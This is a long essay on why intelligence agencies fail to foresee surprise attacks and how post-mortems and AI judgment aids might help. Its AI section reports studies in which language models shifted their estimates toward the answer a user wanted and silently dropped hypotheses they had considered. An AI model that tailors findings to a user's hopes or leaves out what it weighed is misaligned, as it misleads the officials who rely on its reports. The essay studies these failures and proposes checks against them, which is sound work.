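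Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy sent its commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Borneo and parts of South-East Asia as possible targets. The senders thought it was obvious that Hawaii should prepare too. Commanders in Hawaii took the omission to mean that Washington saw no serious threat to them. Wohlstetter concluded that warnings will always be uncertain and that defences have to work without them.

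Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed military intelligence for clinging to a theory known in Israel as "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. Intelligence officers therefore interpreted the Egyptian troop buildup near the Suez Canal as an exercise.

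American and British reviewers of the Iraqi weapons intelligence found that analysts had relied on weak sources, including a defector who invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review also found that officials thought "likely" and "probable" meant slightly different things, but analysts had used them interchangeably for reasons of style. ICD 203's fixed likelihood terms are meant to prevent such confusion.

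The Israeli army published its own inquiries into 7 October in February 2025. Shoval (2025), in *The verdict is clear*, counts 77 reports by 238 investigators. In 2022, military intelligence had obtained "Jericho Wall", Hamas's plan for a mass invasion. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic, partly because they believed that an 11-day war in May 2021 had deterred Hamas. DW reports that the army's investigators later learned Hamas had considered carrying out the plan during that war.

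An expert panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 of the inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* quotes the panel's conclusion that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite". The panel also found a gap, which All Israel News calls a "black hole", from August 2022 until the attack, when nobody followed up on the invasion plan in a continuous and orderly way.

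The reviewers' remedies differed more than their explanations.

| Review | Main recommendations or lessons | What it did not judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agranat Commission, 1973 war | Dismiss senior officers, strengthen research outside military intelligence | Ministers' political responsibility |
| US presidential commission, Iraqi weapons | More competing analysis, stronger central leadership | How officials used the intelligence |
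| Butler review, Iraqi weapons | Better checks on sources | The decision to go to war |
| Israeli army, 7 October | A larger army, constant readiness for a surprise war, more tolerance of dissent | Political leaders' decisions |

The last column matters because an inquiry that may examine only analysts and officers will blame only them. The Israeli army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, has made this complaint. Israel National News reports that he asked for an outside commission to examine how politicians and the military had dealt with each other, including the warnings that decision-makers received.

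Three years after the October 7 attack, Israel had no state commission of inquiry into it. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports critics' fears that evidence will disappear and testimony become confused. In November 2026, parliament voted 65 to 50 to give initial approval to a bill creating a commission, but the bill still had to pass three more readings (Karmel, *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry*). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who had long opposed a state commission, said in December that he would accept one under a unity government (The Times of Israel, *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry*).

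### A warning that came true

From late 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and they published some of the intelligence behind the warning. Several allied governments doubted that Russia would invade, but it did so on 24 February 2022. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to harm Russia so much that it would choose another option.

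Many American officials then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. In March 2022 Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

Russia's troop movements and war plans were mostly puzzles, and American and British intelligence had very good information about them. The Ukrainians' will to fight was closer to a mystery, because it depended on what millions of people would do once the invasion began. The French correctly judged that invading would do Russia great harm, but wrongly inferred that President Putin would hold back. The Americans predicted his decision but misjudged what would follow. Someone who graded the agencies only on whether Russia invaded would miss the lessons from their forecasts of the war itself.

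### Are surprises inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argues that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people are torn about what to conclude from it, and reforms decay once the crisis that prompted them has passed. He argues that remedies such as devil's advocacy and worst-case analysis either demand more time than leaders have or cause new problems. He attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

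The history of the 1973 war supports Betts. Israelis proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and a central evaluation unit, among other changes. Betts matches each proposal with an American counterpart, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. Lessons from different failures can also conflict. A Senate committee thought the American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 came partly from leaders' preference for the latest raw reports over finished analysis. In 1973, the problem was largely that people disregarded raw warning signs because analysts had concluded in finished reports that war was unlikely.

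Israel's experience since then supports his point that reforms decay. Milshtein (2026) argues in *50 years and one day* that Israelis studied 1973 for decades and then repeated many of its patterns, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and more confidence in technology than in cultural understanding. Israel's permanent devil's-advocate unit did not prevent this.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, attributes more of the problem to the analysis itself. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he describes how analysts' conclusions rested mostly on plausible assumptions without anyone noticing. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, and he put up with years of sanctions when he could apparently have ended them by cooperating with inspectors. The obvious explanation was that he still had something to hide. Analysts fitted new reports into this explanation and failed to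 see that much of the evidence also fitted other explanations. They commissioned no red teams or devil's advocates to attack it.

Jervis had earlier reviewed the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran. The agency's analysts assumed that the Shah would crack down hard if the protests against him became dangerous. He hadn't, so the protests seemed not to be dangerous. The assumption was reasonable, but almost nothing short of the Shah's fall could have disproved it. An analyst who wrote it down might at least have noticed that it made the Shah's inaction seem reassuring.

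Even so, Jervis did not think better methods would have led analysts to the truth about Iraq. He thought they would probably still have concluded that Saddam had banned weapons, but with less certainty. That would have improved the analysis but might not have changed any decision, a point on which Jervis and Betts largely agree.

Reformers can reply that even if failures are inevitable, better methods might make them less frequent. Methods that cut an agency's serious failures from four in a decade to three would be worth having, even though Betts would still be right that failures happen. Reformers also point out that the same mistakes recur. Unclear wording misled readers of both the navy's warning in 1941 and the British estimates in 2002, and wording is much easier to fix than a leader's psychology.

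This reply seems right about small, cheap remedies. It is weaker on surprise attacks, which are so rare that nobody could tell an improvement from luck. Betts's point about leaders also implies a limit on what any technique for analysts can achieve. The email quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses shows that the Unit 8200 sergeant whose warning failed before 7 October, known only as V., had based it on Hamas's training exercises. The warning did not fail for lack of better analysis. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Zamir gave V. a certificate of appreciation for "intellectual courage".

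### Why most warnings turn out to be false

Leaders who dismiss warnings are often behaving less foolishly than it later appears. Suppose that 1% of tense months on a border end in an attack. A warning service is good enough to raise the alarm before 90% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in only 5% of the other months. When it warns, the chance of an attack is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.009}{0.0585} \approx 15\%.$$

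About 85% of the warnings are therefore false, although the service makes few mistakes of either kind. Quiet months outnumber attacks by 99 to one, so even a small error rate in quiet months produces more alarms than the attacks do. Over 10,000 tense months, three versions of the service would perform as follows.

| Service | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
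| Original | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Detects 99% of attacks | 1 | 495 | 17% |
| False alarms in only 1% of quiet months | 10 | 99 | 48% |

Reducing false alarms makes a warning much more credible, while improving detection makes it only slightly more so. Inquiries rarely recommend reducing false alarms, because every inquiry starts with a missed attack.

A warning can deserve a response even if the chance of an attack is only about 15%. Suppose mobilising the reserves costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if an attack came. The expected loss from ignoring the warning is $0.154 \times 20 \approx 3.1$ units, so the government should mobilise, even though the mobilisation will usually prove unnecessary. The calculation changes if each mobilisation exhausts the army or provokes the other side.

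This is difficult to keep up in practice. Betts notes that the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973, when none came, than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, later complained that after this mistake he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. But one false alarm is almost no evidence that a service is unreliable. If about 15% of a service's warnings are true, and its warnings are independent, the probability of five false alarms in a row is $0.846^5$, or about 43%. The probability falls below 4% only after about 20 in a row, which would be a good reason to think the service was worse than it claimed.

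A true warning may also look false if the attacker cancels the attack because he has lost the advantage of surprise. And a person who never warns can build up an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who rejected every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. He was right in about 96% of those years, but his record was worthless because the two exceptions were the world wars.

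### How knowing the outcome distorts a review

People who investigate a strategic surprise know how events turned out, which the analysts did not. Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in an experiment published in 1975. Participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage. One group was not told the outcome. Each of the other four groups was told that a different outcome had occurred.

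| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People gave every outcome a probability at least 15 percentage points higher when they believed it had happened, including the three outcomes that had not. Everyone read the same facts, so participants cannot simply have been learning from history. They also judged different facts to be relevant depending on the ending they had read. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

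An inquiry into a strategic surprise can hardly avoid hindsight bias. An analyst might put the chance of an attack at 34%, which is reasonable on the evidence she has. Reviewers who know the attack happened might look at the same file and arrive at 57%. They will blame her for failing to expect an attack that now seems more likely than not. They will also pick out the few reports that pointed to it and wonder how she could have missed them. Wohlstetter made much the same observation about Pearl Harbor, where the signals became clear only after the attack.

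Fischhoff's participants were reading about an obscure war and had no professional reputation at stake. Members of a commission work for months, hear from the analysts and may know about hindsight bias. All this might help them resist it, although telling Fischhoff's participants to ignore the outcome didn't work. Commission members also face pressures that his participants didn't, such as bereaved families who want someone to answer for what happened.

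Inquiries also study failures almost exclusively, which makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose a reviewer finds that analysts explained away contrary reports in nine out of ten failures. If they did the same in nine out of ten cases where their judgment proved correct, the habit has no diagnostic value. Analysts have to explain away some reports, because most evidence is noise. To learn whether they do it too readily, reviewers also have to study periods when no surprise occurred.

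People also judge a decision by how it turned out. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to rate medical and other decisions made under uncertainty. Participants rated the same decision as better when the outcome was good, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. By this standard, 85% of the mobilisations in the worked example would be mistakes, and an official who ignored every warning would usually seem to have decided well.

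An outcome is some evidence of the quality of a decision. A long series of bad results suggests bad judgment, and a surgeon whose patient dies may have known something that the reviewer doesn't. Even one outcome can reveal a false assumption, such as the belief that Hamas was deterred. But to judge whether people were unreasonable to hold that assumption, a reviewer has to look at what they knew at the time.

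### What debriefs achieve

Researchers have much better evidence on a more modest kind of review, the debrief (also called an after-action review), in which people discuss a recent exercise or operation and decide what to do differently next time. Armies have used debriefs for decades, and hospitals and airlines now use them too.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples and found an average effect of $d = 0.67$. Three samples had implausibly large effects, between 2.83 and 4.71. Without them the average was 0.54, which is still a good result for a conversation that averaged about 18 minutes. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79.

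Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as an improvement of about 25%, which refers to percentile points, not a 25% increase in what people achieved. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 puts the average person who had a debrief above about 75% of people who did not, or 25 percentile points above the middle. Their other percentages fit the same conversion.

In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared the same people before and after, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The other 17 had a separate control group and showed a similar effect (0.72, or 0.52 without the outliers), so practice probably doesn't explain most of it. However, researchers often did not assign people at random. The effect was also larger in samples that used someone's opinion of the performance (1.07) than in those that used an objective measure (0.58).

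The larger problem for intelligence agencies is that the tasks studied were trained and repeatable, and 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. A medical team that mishandles a simulated emergency can discuss it for 15 minutes and try a similar one the same afternoon. Analysts who miss an invasion may never face another, and if they do, it will come from a different enemy with a different plan. The results therefore give little reason to expect that a commission of inquiry will improve the next estimate. They are more relevant to work that analysts repeat often, such as short assessments of a border.

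Debriefs also differ in purpose from official inquiries. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a review as a debrief only if participants took an active part, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information and aimed to learn rather than punish. They cite research showing that people become defensive and share less when an evaluation can hurt them. An Israeli state commission can make recommendations about individuals that end their careers, as Karmel writes in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*. A democracy may well need such a body for accountability. But witnesses who could lose their jobs have a strong reason to remember events in a way that protects them, so an agency that also wants to learn should hold a separate review.

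Studying successes seems to help as well. In an experiment published in 2005, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi worked with Israeli soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. Soldiers who discussed both their successes and their failures after each day improved more than those who discussed only their failures. Navigation is another trained task, but the result could plausibly apply more widely, because a team that succeeds by luck will not find out that it was lucky unless somebody asks how it succeeded.

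### A review that hides the ending

An agency could combine these findings into a better kind of post-mortem.

1. When analysts issue an important judgment, they record its probability, their main reasons, the assumptions it depends on and what would change their minds.
2. Some months later, reviewers draw cases by lot from all the recorded judgments. They include successes, false alarms and quiet periods when nobody warned of anything.
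3. The reviewers receive only what the analysts had at the time. Without knowing the outcome, they estimate the probability themselves and assess the reasoning.
4. Someone reveals the outcome. The reviewers and analysts discuss which assumptions it disproved, and whether anyone could have checked them earlier.

The written record is necessary because memory changes to fit events. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things they believed had happened. A dated note prevents this and also protects analysts who gave a sensible estimate but were unlucky.

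Choosing cases at random gives reviewers something to compare failures with. The warning service in the worked example would raise about five false alarms in every 100 ordinary months and miss about one attack in every 1,000. Reviewers would therefore see far more false alarms, which make leaders stop listening, than a commission does. They would probably have to add some missed attacks deliberately, because a random sample would contain hardly any.

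Hiding the outcome works best for minor cases. Any reviewer would recognise the file on the 7 October attack even with the names removed, and so would an AI system trained on news coverage of it. For a famous case, reviewers could instead list the other outcomes that seemed possible at the time and explain how the same evidence might have led to each. This would at least remind them that the analysts had to choose among several plausible outcomes. Routine judgments are easier to disguise, and agencies make enough of them to learn from the results within a year or two.

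The fourth step helps the agency learn from the outcome. Suppose analysts give an attack a 10% chance, the attack happens, and reviewers who don't know the outcome also arrive at 10%. The analysts probably reasoned well on the evidence they had, so retraining them would achieve little. The agency might do better to look for missing sources or prepare for attacks it considers unlikely, as Wohlstetter advised. If the reviewers had arrived at 60%, the analysis would deserve more attention.

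No published trial seems to have tested this whole procedure on intelligence analysts. An agency could begin by giving two groups of reviewers the same files from past cases and telling only one group how each case ended. If the informed group graded the analysts much more harshly than the other group after failures and more kindly after successes, the agency would know how much luck had affected the grades in its ordinary post-mortems.

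## Building an AI aid from these techniques

After a failure, intelligence agencies have usually changed how their analysts work. They can now also give some of the work to AI, drawing on the techniques developed for human analysts. The designer of an AI judgment aid must decide which part of judgment it will support, whether the AI model or the person will carry out the technique, when the aid will be used, and what record it will leave. Most current aids use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

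### What agencies say they are doing

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expects "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, these assistants will help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while humans continue to make the important decisions. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some for translation and data processing.

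The CIA's leaders want to move quickly. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

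In *ai and expertise*, another article from the center, Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Officials can't watch a foreign government's meetings or read every intercept, so they delegate the watching and interpreting to an intelligence service. An analyst who uses an AI aid delegates some of that interpreting again. An official who reads the result then has to trust a judgment that the analyst may not have fully worked through.

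These statements describe plans and activity. They don't show whether analysts judge better with AI, so evidence on that has to come from research outside the agencies.

### Which part of judgment to help with

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, where $g$ is an effect size much like $d$). The losses came in tasks where people made decisions. Results were significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as a text.

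A person can make a good AI system worse by overruling it. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and an analyst overrules it on 20 of them. If she chooses those 20 at random, she spoils about 16 correct answers and corrects about four wrong ones, so the score falls from 80 to about 68. To improve on the aid, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Because the aid is wrong only a fifth of the time, she needs some way to recognise its mistakes.

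Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since. Schoenegger and colleagues' *AI-Augmented Predictions* reports a more recent trial with 991 people. People who forecast with help from a strong language model were 24–28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no forecasts. One version of the strong model had instructions based on the habits of excellent forecasters, and the other was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The second version helped almost as much as the first, although the gap widened when the researchers left out one unusual question. An aid can therefore improve people's answers even when some of its advice is bad.

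The difference between deciding and creating suggests that an aid should propose things for the analyst to consider more often than it recommends conclusions. In the Iraqi case, it could help with each part of judgment, but each kind of help carries its own risk.

| Part of judgment | A job for the aid | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Suggest asking whom Saddam fears, as well as what weapons he has | The new question is interesting but no official needs the answer |
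| Finding explanations | Add explanations missing from the analyst's list | A long list makes unlikely explanations look likelier |
| Weighing evidence | Ask how likely each report would be under every explanation | The analyst accepts the model's ratings without reading the reports |
| Exposing assumptions | Point out that the case depends on innocent governments cooperating with inspectors | The aid lists 30 assumptions, most of them harmless |
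| Comparing options | Describe how each policy would turn out if Saddam is armed and if he is bluffing | Vivid stories stand in for probabilities |

### Letting the model carry out the technique

Analysts often complain that structured techniques take too long. A language model can fill in a matrix in seconds, so one obvious design is to have the model carry out the technique and give the analyst the result. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models produce better hypotheses this way.

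In the HypoArena benchmark, a model receives the facts of a case and must propose hypotheses worth investigating. Of the 988 cases, 363 resemble intelligence work because they concern industrial and transport accidents, computer failures and the finances of large companies. The other 625 come from biomedicine, machine learning and social science.

The raw material was finished documents whose authors already knew the answer, so the researchers had to remove the answers. For an accident report, the process went like this:

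1. An AI agent rewrote the report as a factual record. It kept the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history, and took out the official cause, the recommendations and phrases such as "contributed to".
2. A second AI agent checked the record for leaks and for lost detail, and sent it back for revision if it failed.
3. The first agent wrote a set of hypotheses that the remaining facts could support. The researchers kept these hidden from the models and used them as a reference set.
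4. The second agent checked that the reference set was faithful to the report and that the facts supported it.

For scientific papers, the first agent could also search for background material, but only material older than the paper. Human experts then examined 60 of the finished cases, and 92% passed every check. The biomedical cases had the lowest pass rate, at 80%.

Zhong and colleagues had no single correct answer to score against, so they used forced choice, much as SWARM had done with arguments. A separate language model judged two sets of hypotheses against the facts. It either chose the better set and indicated whether the difference was large, or declared a tie. It judged each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

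A statistical model then turned these verdicts into ratings. It gives each competitor a strength, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+\theta\sqrt{ab}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their strengths and $\theta$ reflects how common ties are. If A has a strength of 4, B has a strength of 1 and $\theta$ is 0.5, A wins 4/6 of the time, B wins 1/6 and they tie in the remaining 1/6. The researchers report strengths as ratings around a starting value of 1,500.

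Fifteen models worked through all the cases twice, once answering directly and once with 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH, devil's advocacy, the premortem, an assumptions check and brainstorming. They could use several techniques in a row, passing their notes from each to the next.

The techniques had no consistent effect. They raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, and the size of the change was almost unrelated to how good the model was without them (rank correlation −0.10). Kimi K2.5, the model that gained 88 points, went from winning 12% of its comparisons to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models without the techniques, fell from 72% to 57%.

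Averaging the ratings by type of case reveals a clearer pattern. The scientific cases asked for one hypothesis, and the others asked for several.

| Model | Change over all cases | Change where the task asked for several hypotheses | Change where it asked for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +144 | +33 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | +72 | −34 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | +24 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −34 | −54 |
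| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −15 | −101 |
| Average of all 15 | 0 | +25 | −25 |

The techniques helped 11 of the 15 models when the task asked for several hypotheses, and hurt 12 of the 15 when it asked for one. This may be because most of the techniques help people consider more possibilities. But the two kinds of case also come from different fields, so the number of hypotheses may not be the reason.

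Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' working notes and found a failure they call candidate compression. A model would identify several plausible explanations, then leave most of them out of its final answer. In the Iraqi case, a model might consider that Saddam was hiding weapons, bluffing or resentful, but report only the first. The researchers saw this in particular examples and don't say how often it happened. A designer can still guard against it with little effort by making the aid list every hypothesis it considered and explain why it dropped any of them.

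Three things limit what can be concluded from the gains and losses. The models chose their own techniques, so the results don't show whether any particular technique, such as ACH, helped or hurt. Using techniques also gave the models more steps to work on a case, and extra work without any technique might have had a similar effect. Finally, the judge was instructed to prefer a few well-supported hypotheses to many loosely supported ones, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a wider search.

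The AI judge seems fairly good. In 1,500 comparisons, human experts ranked the models much as it did, although they agreed far less about biomedicine than about finance. A second AI judge produced nearly the same ranking, though it gave the same verdict as the first in only 66% of individual comparisons. But the second judge compared only answers produced without the techniques, so the measured effect of the techniques depends on the first judge alone.

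HypoArena also doesn't measure whether a model found the true cause. For accident cases, the agent that wrote the reference set had instructions to identify the official cause and then approach the case from a different angle, so the three models that beat the reference set did not necessarily outdo the accident investigators. A model could also name the real cause of an explosion and lose the comparison because its evidence was thin.

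### When the user wants a particular answer

A model that carries out the analysis alone may also respond to what its user hopes to find. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested 14 models on a problem with a known answer. The test used five years of simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. Prices then rose by about 7–10% in three of the six departments and did not change in the other three, for an average rise of about 4.2% by the end. The rises were gradual, amid seasonal swings and random shocks, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have given the wrong answer.

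Each model received the same data with one of three requests. The neutral request was to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to "show that" they do, and in the third, to show that they do not. The researchers ran most combinations 30 times.

They measured accuracy from the neutral runs, and stability by how far a model's estimate fell when the user wanted to find no effect. If a model's average estimate for a department is 8% after the neutral request and 2% after the negative one, it has given up

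$$\frac{8-2}{8} = 75\%$$

of its finding. The models that were most accurate after the neutral request were often the ones that gave up most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted none. The pattern was similar when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

Part of this pattern may come from how stability is measured. A model that analyses the data badly and reports the same wrong figure every time would look perfectly stable. A model also has to find the effect before it can abandon it, so weak models have fewer correct findings to abandon. Fourteen models are a small sample for a general claim about how accuracy and stability relate.

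Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant could present the findings tactfully without changing the estimates, even when a user asks it to "show" something. They are replying to another possible objection, that such a user has asked for advocacy and the model is only following instructions. Their reply seems right for an official who will act on the number. Even if she wanted a one-sided brief, she would still need to know that it was one.

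Intelligence analysts face a similar pressure when a policymaker clearly hopes for a certain answer, which is why ICD 203 requires analysis to be politically independent. In 2002, an analyst with a career to protect could tell, without being ordered to find weapons in Iraq, that this conclusion would be welcome. Language models don't have careers, but developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers they like. Allen and Peterson suggest that this training, together with a better grasp of what users imply, could explain why capable models shift their answers toward what users seem to want.

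The problem is easier to detect in a model than in an analyst, because an agency can give a model the same file in three fresh sessions, while an analyst can't forget what the president wants and start again. Allen and Peterson recommend comparing neutral, confirming and disconfirming versions of a question. Suppose an aid puts the chance that Iraq has banned weapons at 75% after a neutral request, 90% when the user wants to show that it has them, and 30% when the user wants to show that it doesn't. The official would learn that the figure depends heavily on what the user wants to show. Similar answers would be reassuring only about this problem, because the aid could still be wrong every time if all its sources share a false assumption.

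### Do copies of a model count as separate judges?

A designer can easily run one model 25 times and average the answers, but this reduces random variation without correcting any error the runs share. Suppose a model, asked repeatedly whether Saddam has stockpiles, gives probabilities that average 70% and typically vary by 10 percentage points from run to run. The average of 25 runs will typically vary by only two points, but it will stay close to 70%, however wrong that is. Agreement among the runs shows only that the model is consistent, because they amount to one judge answering 25 times.

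Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, use the same distinction to design an analysis system. They divide a model's error into variance, which changes from run to run, and bias, which doesn't. Averaging reduces variance. To reduce bias, they break a question into smaller ones that the model can check against data.

Different models are more useful than copies of one model, but their errors are still not independent. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

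A panel of five leading models is worth more than one judge but probably much less than five independent judges, for the same reason that a panel of like-minded experts gains little from extra members. Telling one copy of a model to answer as an economist and another as a general may produce a wider range of possible explanations. But it doesn't give either copy new information, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident. A designer who wants independent judgments would do better to give the models different evidence or include people who have sources the models lack.

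### An AI critic in the group

In other designs, people make the judgment and the aid challenges it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) tested this with groups that made decisions using an AI model's recommendations, while a language model played devil's advocate. When the devil's advocate argued against the AI's recommendation, there were signs that groups became better at telling when to rely on the recommendation. The devil's advocate didn't usually make the work feel much harder. Many human-AI combinations are disappointing because people rely on the AI at the wrong times, so these results are encouraging.

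The designer of such a critic has to make many small choices when writing its instructions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses a model as devil's advocate for groups choosing among applicants. The model has to identify the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It should challenge the group "gently but clearly", and it may not invent facts about the applicants or say which of their qualities matter most.

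It also may not mention which information is private and which is public. This suggests that an AI critic with access to everyone's notes could do better than a human one on a hidden-profile problem, by pointing a participant to a fact that only she has. In an intelligence agency, though, some facts are private because colleagues lack permission to see them, and even a hint could reveal them.

An AI critic may also change how people in a group treat one another. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that the AI devil's advocate made disagreeing less lonely: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another participant preferred to decide without AI and save the effort if the outcome would be the same anyway. The study hypothesizes that a moderate amount of challenge improves decisions and makes people want more of it,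 while too much tires them and makes them stop using the aid, but a few interview remarks can't establish this.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers two ways an AI can help people who disagree with more powerful colleagues, by offering counterarguments or by mediating. Counterarguments from an AI could spare a junior analyst some of the risk of disagreeing, but her colleagues may dismiss them more easily than her own sincere objection. A cautious design would let the AI raise a counterargument, then ask whether anyone in the room really holds that view.

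### When the aid should step in

An aid that gives its opinion first can undo the main advantage of using several analysts. If five analysts read the same AI assessment before making their own estimates, any mistake in it can affect all five. An aid modeled on the IDEA protocol would instead show its estimate and reasons only after the analysts had made their own first estimates.

Good trials of AI-supported premortems are scarce, but the same order makes sense for them. Team members should write their own lists of reasons for the failure before the aid adds any. Otherwise they may accept a fluent list, and the colleague who knows about a slow algorithm may never mention it. The aid can then look for kinds of failure nobody has listed, and prompt the team to consider what it could have done about each one.

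In a Delphi panel, an AI system could read the panellists' reasons between rounds and group similar ones together. This would save a human facilitator a lot of reading on a panel of 100. But a summary usually gives more space to common points, and the most valuable reason may come from one person. In the example of the Iraqi chemical stockpile, only analyst A mentioned that old nerve agent would have decayed. A summary reading "most panellists cite unaccounted-for production" would be accurate but omit the best argument. The system should therefore keep every original reason available and flag those that contain a fact nobody else has mentioned.

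Timing also depends on how much of the analyst's attention the aid demands. An aid that interrupts after every paragraph will raise so many false alarms that analysts stop reading them, much as readers stopped heeding Israel's permanent devil's advocate. It could instead wait until the analyst has written a conclusion and some reasons, then raise only its most serious objection. Analysts could ask for more objections.

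### Teaching the person instead

An agency may not need an aid for every weakness in judgment, because training can reduce some of them. Davis was right that knowing about biases does little by itself, but practice with feedback seems to do more.

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), research from the Sirius programme, Morewedge and colleagues tested two kinds of training. Some people played a computer game that gave practice and personal feedback on biases such as confirmation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Others watched an instructional video. The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% both times.

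People in those tests could see fairly clearly that their biases were being examined. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge removed that hint in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave 290 graduate students a single training session and a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The course timetable determined whether each student trained before or after the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option, which people reach by looking only for confirming evidence.

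This is better evidence than most structured techniques have, because it shows people making a better choice in a task where nobody had reminded them to watch for bias. But the task was a teaching case with a known weakness built into it, and the real problems analysts face may be less similar to their training. An aid could complement training because it can supply what training can't, such as an explanation from another field that the analyst has never heard of. Training should also make analysts better at noticing when an aid has used only the evidence that fits its first answer, though none of these studies tested that.

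### What record the aid should leave

In a chat with a language model, the conclusion, evidence and assumptions are scattered through pages of conversation, so an analyst who changes her mind about one report can't easily see what else should change. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps the argument on the screen, where both the person and the model can work on it.

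GroundWork uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into the claim, the evidence for it, the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant, support for that rule, limits on the claim, and objections. It first extracts these parts from a set of documents and links each one to its source. The analyst then moves them into a workspace, connects them and adds her own.

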